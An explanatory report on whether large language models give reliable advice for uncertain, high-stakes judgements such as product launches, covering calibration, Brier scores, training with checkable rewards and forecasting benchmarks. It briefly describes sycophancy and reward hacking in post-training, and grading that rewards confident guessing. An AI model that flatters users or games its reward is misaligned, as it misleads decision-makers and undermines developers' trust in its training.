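# Reliability of large language models for uncertain high-stakes judgements

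## What is an uncertain high-stakes judgement, and when is one reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text. Then, in post-training, people or automated graders rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take questions and give answers in ordinary language. A user can describe a business plan or a diagnosis and ask what to do, and the model will return an analysis, a recommendation and, on request, a probability.

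A model generates advice on an uncertain high-stakes judgement by the same process it uses for arithmetic or code, and the prose is equally fluent. Jadad (2025) notes in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* that people who rate models' replies sometimes reward fluent agreement over a correct but unwelcome reply. This leaves models prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

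### Checkable tasks and strategic decisions

Much of the work people give to models produces output they can check before they act on it. A programmer who asks for a function to sort customer records can test it in seconds and, if it fails, simply try again. A task like this is verifiable, meaning that someone can check the answer easily and reliably before anyone acts on it. Mathematical proofs are also verifiable, now that software can check them line by line.

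A decision to enter a market can't be tested in advance the way code can. Its outcome is uncertain even to a person who holds all the information available today, because it depends on rivals, customers and regulators who have yet to act. Feedback is also delayed. Sales figures arrive months or years after the firm has hired staff and signed leases, too late to correct the decision. By then the firm has passed its commitment point, after which it can no longer reverse its choice cheaply. There are also few comparable cases, since a firm may launch only a handful of products in a decade, each under different conditions, whereas a programmer can run a thousand tests in a morning. Jadad compares such decisions to the choice of a cancer treatment, where verification also comes too late to prevent harm, although clinical trials often give doctors comparable cases.

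These features vary in degree and do not always occur together. A weather forecaster faces uncertain outcomes but learns the result the next day, hundreds of times a year. A firm can delay committing to a product by trying it in one city first. All four features together remove the ordinary ways of finding out whether an adviser is any good, which is a problem when the decision-maker has money, health or safety at stake.

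It also takes away what advisers, at least human ones, need to become good. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that expertise requires experience with immediate, accurate feedback, which experience can provide only when the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, reached a similar view from two research traditions that many regard as opposed. They concluded that how far to trust a professional's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and what chance the person had to learn its regularities.

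### A launch that costs 10 million

Suppose a firm can spend 10 million to launch a product that returns 30 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected profit in millions is 30*p* − 10, which is zero when *p* is one third. The firm should launch if *p* is higher than that and hold back if it is lower, provided that it can bear the loss and has no better use for the money.

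If the true chance is instead 25%, the launch has an expected loss of 2.5 million (0.25 × 30 − 10). Suppose the firm uses a model that estimates the chance at 45%. The calculation now gives an expected gain of 3.5 million (0.45 × 30 − 10), so an error of 20 percentage points has changed the expected result by 6 million and reversed the decision. The 45% figure would not alarm a reader, because it is below one half and the analysis around it might well emphasise the risks. An error of the same size could be harmless elsewhere on the scale. If the true chance were 60% and the model estimated 80%, the firm would correctly launch with either figure.

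The model's figure is a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if some other event or choice happens first. Here, that choice is the firm's decision to launch. If the firm declines, nobody learns whether the product would have sold, so the record of outcomes covers only the launches it approves.

That record can also mislead. If the true chance of success is 25%, one such launch in four still makes the firm 20 million, but a firm that kept making the same decision would lose an average of 2.5 million per launch. A launch with an even chance has an expected gain of 5 million and still fails half the time. People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and monetary gambles to their subjects and told them how each had turned out. The subjects understood that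 they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with a plan registered in advance, confirmed the effect with 692 online participants, compared with 20 in the original experiment. Outcome bias is one of many cognitive biases, which are systematic rather than random departures from a stated standard of good judgement. It is also a reason to ask whether a judgement is defensible, meaning that its evidence, reasoning and checks would satisfy a competent reviewer whatever the outcome.

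### Scoring a stated probability

A single launch cannot show whether 25% or 45% was the better figure, since both allow for success and for failure. A long run of forecasts can. A forecaster has good calibration if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. The usual summary of a forecasting record is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

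Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster with no useful information. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). Researchers can use such scores to compare models with superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments.

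The launch has a true 25% chance of success, so a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875 and a forecast of 45% has an expected score of 0.2275. The gap of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. The 45% forecast still scores better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so a forecaster can beat that baseline and still give advice on the wrong side of the break-even line. Detecting a gap that small also takes many cases, and few firms have even ten comparable launches. In ten launches with a true success rate of 25%, four or more will succeed about 22% of the time, and 45% would then look like the better estimate.

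### Four meanings of "reliable"

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with documented evidence. People who call a model's advice reliable often don't say which of at least four things they mean. They may mean that the model is accurate on average, that it is calibrated, that it gives a consistent answer when the user rewords the question, or that it avoids rare but disastrous errors. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.

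An adviser can be accurate on average and still be nearly useless. If three in four product launches fail, an adviser that always predicts failure is right 75% of the time but never identifies a launch worth making. Calibration alone is not enough either, because an adviser that gives every launch a 25% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a strong product from a weak one.

In mathematics, one model showed the opposite combination, real skill with very poor calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that already had solutions or lacked a clear and faithful statement. The model solved nine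 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by software. Its success rate was therefore 10.3%, but its average stated probability was 61.7%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% throughout. Its ranking of the problems was still informative, since it solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

Some of that gap may come from the design, because the model chose its own problems and kept only those with high ratings. Selecting this way tends to favour overestimates. A firm makes the same kind of selection when it asks a model for its most promising launches.

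Results on more ordinary questions are mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026, which newer models have since overtaken. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the 15 models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access, whose confidence closely tracked their knowledge, answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105. One volunteer is a very small sample, but the comparison shows how a less accurate adviser can give probabilities about as useful as those of a more accurate one.

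Consistency is separate from accuracy on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 85.8% when models had to answer all four variants correctly on four attempts each. The researchers built the set from questions that at least one model had already failed, and most of the errors involved images, so these figures do not apply directly to business advice.

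*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) is more relevant to the launch example because it deals with probability judgements. Across 24 scenarios, ordinary paraphrases left the judgement within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the possible states cut that share to between 70.8% and 81.3%. If the firm's estimate rose from 30% to 40% because somebody pasted in the market research first, an expected loss of 1 million would become an expected gain of 2 million. Even perfect consistency would not protect the firm, because a model can return 45% every time and still be wrong.

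Averages tend to hide rare disasters. Suppose an adviser's recommendations earn 1 million each on 99 decisions and lose 60 million on one. The average is a gain of 390,000 per decision, but a firm with 50 million in capital goes bankrupt if the loss comes early. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a separate hard constraint. Past success is also weak evidence of safety, since an adviser with a 1% chance of disaster per decision gets through 100 decisions without one about 37% of the time.

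They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Of its components, calibration improved noticeably, while consistency from run to run improved little. Severe violations were rare in the customer-service tasks, where the most common fault was a wrong charge or refund.

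Which meaning of "reliable" matters most depends on who is asking. A firm that can absorb a loss of 10 million and expects to face many such choices needs probability estimates that are well calibrated around one third. But a firm that would not survive the loss has more reason to worry about the single bad case, and should not decide on a favourable expected value alone.

### How widely people already use such advice

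Workers already use these systems for a good deal of analysis and evaluation. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and found that 49% supported cognitive work, which covers analysing information, solving problems, evaluating and thinking creatively. The data are the vendor's own and the category is broad, so the figure gives little idea of how many conversations contributed to a high-stakes decision.

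In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers, all of whom used AI at work and were employed by companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees below them. With 503 executives in the sample, the difference between executives and managers is within sampling error, but the gap between either group and other employees is far too large to be explained by it. Peck cautions that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions.

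Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes part of the gap to differences in their work. Leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, while their employees deal with specifics, where AI's weaknesses show. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, although executives are also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubt. Fact-checking can catch an invented statistic in the case for a launch, but it cannot settle whether the chance of success is 45% or 25%.

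## Why might skill at checkable tasks fail to carry over?

Some of a model's skill at proving theorems and repairing large programs probably carries over to estimating a launch's chance of success, since all of these tasks call for careful reasoning. A model that makes fewer slips in algebra should also make fewer in a cash-flow projection. But developers build much of that skill with training methods that need a checker, and users often rely on a checker again when they use the model. A firm has no such checker for its launch before it commits the 10 million.

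### How a checker shapes training

Developers teach models mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program gets a numerical reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version with verifiable rewards as a change to training on human feedback, with an automatic check replacing the reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer.

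The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model samples 16 answers. Software compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a program against a set of tests. In the simplest case a correct answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

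advantage of answer *i* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as rechecking an earlier step spread because they occur more often in answers that pass. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

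Most requests for advice have no answer key. For these, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies, using an earlier DeepSeek model to judge which reply in each pair was better. Other developers use human raters. Either way, replies are scored before anyone knows how the advice turns out, so an analysis of a launch can earn a high score even if the launch would fail. This favours analyses that sound right. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its final round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

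Raters' approval is still a useful training signal. An experienced rater will notice a business plan that ignores the main competitor, and a model trained on such ratings should make that mistake less often. But the rater can't tell whether 45% or 25% is the better estimate for a particular launch, so the model can't learn this from the ratings.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested more directly whether models that can recognise how a scientific advance might work can also predict whether it will happen. Their questions were based on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time when choosing which of four technical approaches would achieve an advance, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right only 49.1% of the time when predicting whether an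 advance would happen by a given date, and none of the six models did better than 52.6%.

The second result needs some caution. GPT-5.4 did almost as badly on findings published before its training data ended, so not knowing the future can't be the only difficulty. The false statements were altered versions of real findings, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart from the true ones.

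### Many attempts and a single commitment

A checker is just as useful after training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the checker will identify any valid proof. Without a checker, the user has 100 candidate proofs and no easy way to pick a valid one. Taking the most common answer sometimes helps, and it raised the DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy to 86.7%, but it fails when that answer is wrong.

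The machine-checked proofs of 2026 depended a good deal on software that could reject faulty attempts. When Khaitan and colleagues tried ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures, it failed on 78. Those failures used computing time but did little other harm, because nobody had to rely on a proof that the software had not accepted. If a firm launched 87 products with the same success rate, earning 20 million on each success and losing 10 million on each failure, it would lose 600 million overall.

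Agents have done less well at research without an automatic checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

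The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty servers. The original authors thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents had trouble deciding what to pursue and when to start again. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches on weak evidence within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had 110 hours left.

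A reviewing program rejected one draft after another of the agents' papers and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and the papers remained poor. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between producing good research and recognising bad research. If the gap is real, developers might use the reviewer as a training signal. But because both papers were poor, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

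The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting, the version that solved nine conjectures for Khaitan and colleagues, and saw much the same failures. But two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team also disclose that they were already known as sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement. Experts can judge a research paper within days, so the study is stronger evidence about work that lacks an automatic checker than about outcomes that nobody can yet know.

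### Grading that rewards a guess

Even when questions have definite answers, the usual way of scoring them discourages models from expressing uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why models continue to make confident false statements. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the other gave partial credit at most.

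They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when its expected score is positive. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. When expanded, both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves *p* > *t*.

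For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

The launch from the previous section follows the same rule. Success earns the firm 20 million after costs and failure loses it 10 million, so the penalty is half the reward. Setting *t*/(1 − *t*) to 0.5 gives a threshold of one third, which is the break-even probability. Ordinary grading sets *t* to zero, like a launch that loses nothing if it fails. Tuning a model to do well on such tests does little to train it to distinguish a 25% chance from a 45% one, since answering raises the expected score in both cases.

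Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and did not train a model under the new rule. A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is 80% confident but right half the time would answer and lose an average of one point per question (0.5 − 0.5 × 3).

### How long it takes to identify the better adviser

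A firm could ignore how its adviser was trained and simply keep score. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if the advisers were equally good. The standard formula for the number of decisions it needs from each adviser is:

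*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. A programmer can run 356 tests on each of two coding assistants in a morning, but a firm that makes five major decisions a year with each adviser would need about 71 years to collect as many results.

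Larger differences show up sooner. Telling an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time takes 32 decisions each, or a little over six years. Asking both advisers about the same decisions can also help. If they disagree on only a fifth of them, about 155 shared decisions are enough to tell 70% accuracy from 60%, but collecting those would still take 31 years, and the firm would have replaced any current model long before then.

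Few human executives make enough comparable decisions to prove their skill either, and by Kahneman and Klein's standard their intuition also deserves little trust. The shortage of evidence is therefore a reason to doubt the model's advice, but not a reason to prefer the executive's judgement.

### Can a model trained on the past do strategy?

Some strategy scholars think there is a more fundamental obstacle than missing feedback. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), published in *Strategy Science*, collects short essays by members of a conference panel on both sides of the argument.

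Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because strategy depends on forward-looking causal reasoning, which means working out how an untried action could cause a result that past data do not suggest. Models learn statistical patterns in past text and recombine them. Felin and Matthias Holweg give the example of a hypothetical language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The model's answer would be that the theory is wrong, because that was the view in nearly all its training data.

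Felipe Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience. His reply applies to the Galileo example, since many learned people in 1633 also rejected the theory. Felin could answer that the model should be compared with Galileo himself, because a strategy creates an advantage only when its author sees something that competitors have missed. But the example assumes what the model would do instead of showing it. Felin cites a real case, Ranke-4B, a family of models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on texts from before dates such as 1913 or 1946. Felin reports that these models restate the dominant beliefs of their time but gives no scores. The models are also small, so their failures would not establish what larger ones can do.

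Felin holds that a language model cannot go beyond its training data, in science or in strategy, but a model has recently proved conjectures that no one had proved before. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride also argues that models cannot make scientific breakthroughs, because they favour whatever was most common in their training text. Reinforcement learning weakens that argument, because it makes a model more likely to use reasoning that reached a correct answer, however rare that reasoning was in the text. Success in mathematics may still fail to carry over to questions whose answers cannot be checked quickly. Software could sort the valid proofs from the invalid ones, whereas nobody in 1633 had a quick test for Galileo's theory, and a firm has none for an unusual product.

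Felin's best evidence is a 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that venture capital investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools moved towards start-ups resembling past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. Most of an investor's profit may come from such companies, so an investor could predict more accurately on average and still earn less. However, the tools were mainly predictive analytics, and a language model might behave differently.

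Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers make it verifiable. Chess programs improved because every game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no comparable signal. Csaszar proposes creating one with three kinds of test: forecasts of results such as product launches or share-price reactions, expert ratings of competing plans, and assessments of abilities such as causal reasoning. Some of these signals are weaker than they look, because a share price on the day of an announcement reflects what investors expect, and an expert's rating reflects what the expert finds convincing. In a study by Csaszar and others, experienced investors preferred a model's business plans to those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up accelerator, but this doesn't show that the model's plans would have made more money.

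Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist on the panel, writes that a firm that runs many marketing campaigns can collect enough results to train a model on them, but that for a major and original decision, it isn't clear what the correct labels would look like. Csaszar similarly advises firms to use AI where outcomes can be verified and feedback is quick, and to keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak.

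The introductory essay to the same special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how deep the reasoning must be. The essay gives four conditions for handing over a decision: frequent feedback, limited or reversible losses, a clear objective and someone accountable for the result. Adjusting prices in response to competitors can meet all four, but entering a new market usually can't. If the prediction is right, firms will gather years of evidence that AI sets prices well but very little about whether it chooses markets well. A manager could easily mistake the pricing record for evidence that AI can choose markets.

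### Training on forecasts that have since resolved

For forecasting, one kind of uncertain judgement, developers have already built the signal that Csaszar wants. Someone training a model in 2026 can use events from 2025 instead of waiting for new outcomes. The developer picks a model whose training data end before the event, shows it only news from before the forecast date and asks for a probability. The developer already knows the outcome, so can use a scoring rule to reward the forecast immediately.

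In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 5,120 questions about politics, economics and business. Their model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. They then tested it on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. The trained model's calibration error also fell by about half.

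In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports a similar gain from training on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. So models can learn from delayed outcomes, because the noise in individual outcomes averages out over thousands of questions.

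The details of training matter more for forecasting than for mathematics. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that dividing by the standard deviation, as in the DeepSeek formula above, can teach a model the wrong probability. If a launch has a true 25% chance of success and the model's sampled forecasts all lie close to 25%, their Brier scores spread about three times as widely when the launch succeeds as when it fails. Dividing by the spread therefore gives failures too much weight, and under the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, training would move the model's forecast from 25% towards 10%. They left out the division. When they tested restoring it, the probabilities got worse but the model's accuracy in picking the most likely outcome hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

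The choice of training questions matters too. *Curating the Future* generated questions from daily news and found that performance fell until the questions were selected carefully. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would do better, but early attempts with reinforcement learning alone produced reward hacking and incomplete reasoning.

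Training can improve a model's forecasts without making them useful. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a small model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and taught it to search for its own evidence. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and on 265 new questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model to run, which scored 0.256. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both. The questions were hard because the researchers left out any with a market price near 0% or 100%, but the market price still scored 0.189. When the models were given that price, none reliably beat it.

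These studies also use questions that resolve quickly, in days to several weeks for Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues and in 7 to 90 days for Afifi and colleagues. It may take years to learn whether a launch has succeeded, and in that time customers and competitors can change enough to make the older cases a poor guide.

Developers could address the shortage of cases by pooling launches from many firms. A thousand firms each making five major decisions a year would produce 5,000 outcomes, about as many as there are questions in *Future-as-Label*. Felin would object that a model trained this way learns what works on average, while a strategy depends on what makes one firm different. Developers could test that objection by training the model on older launches and scoring it on later, unusual ones. It would be harder to correct for the launches that firms declined, because they have no outcomes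 to train on. Their absence could leave the model too optimistic about a product that most managers would have turned down.

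## How well do models forecast events whose outcome is unknown?

In several tests, the best AI forecasting systems now predict public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Since neither people nor models can look up the outcome of a future event, this is strong evidence that uncertainty alone does not prevent a model from forecasting well. However, most of the questions resolve within days or months, and few are about the consequences of a particular choice, which is what a firm considering a launch wants to know.

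### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. A new round of 500 questions opens every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was whether a measure of expected US inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

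AI systems enter at different times and answer different questions, some much harder than others. To make them comparable, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, adjust each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question with forecast *p*, market price *m* (the site's own probability on the day forecasts are due) and outcome *y*, the adjustment is:

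adjusted score = (*p* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)²

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and another averages 0.06 where the market scored 0.05. The first has the better adjusted score, −0.02 against 0.01, despite the worse raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. The leaderboard then adds back an average level of difficulty, so the published figures look like ordinary Brier scores.

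On that scale the superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. A later trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* projected that models would match superforecasters in the spring of 2027. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the forecasting company Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

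The *p*-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The *p*-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore do not establish a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate.

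Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these the better test of judgement because many concern novel, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which models do well. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions alone.

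### How Cassi's system makes a forecast

Cassi's system uses several models and a search service for each question. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the version that was on the leaderboard in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system first writes sub-questions and search queries. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the system might ask about recent inflation and what the bank's officials have said. The search service retrieves current articles, and the system discards those that are old or irrelevant.

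Several models, which in the January version were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, then forecast from this material. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a single probability. Finally, if the question comes from a prediction site, the system compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

This last review improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The best systems trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 at the time, so a good part of the system's accuracy came from the market. Cassi does not statistically correct the final probabilities, because it finds current models already well calibrated on such questions.

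The elaborate design may matter less than the models it uses. xAI tied with Cassi in January by averaging eight forecasts from an early version of its Grok 4.20 model, equipped with ordinary search and programming tools. Still, a firm that types a question into a general assistant may get worse forecasts than these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot, which combined Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a news service, ranked 33rd of the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions in the site's spring 2026 cup.

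### Is the comparison with superforecasters fair?

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison between models and superforecasters. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Its own research found that teams beat individuals. The latest models have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered, and the institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing the two groups becomes less reliable over time.

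The human record is also short. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved market questions. On those questions the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval is wider than the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in October 2025. Dominus also found that correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters received moved their score by only 0.0006. The age and small size of the sample therefore look like bigger problems than the lack of shared questions.

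The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. The closest substitute for a current human score comes from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Across 16 races, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The margin is similar to that in 2024. However, Good Judgment scored its own forecasters, Senate results tend to be correlated, and no AI system took part.

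Good Judgment's other main complaint is that ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system could score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

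But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written explanations refer to them. They scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the prices they were given. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, found something similar. Its system was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone, so the system must have picked up information that the traders had missed or underweighted.

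Good Judgment counters this with a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. It says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but on a single question that difference changes the Brier score by less than 0.01.

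The number of entries is a further difficulty because, as superforecasters pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, if enough systems take a test, one will pass by luck. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is not quite convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for topping the same leaderboard. A cleaner method is to choose the best systems on one set of questions and test them on another.

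### Ten professionals against 274 bots

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots (programs that forecast without human help). It takes the ten bots that score best on questions only bots answer and compares them, as a team, with a team of ten professional forecasters on a separate set of questions. The professionals forecast in the same season as the bots, so the human score is current, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

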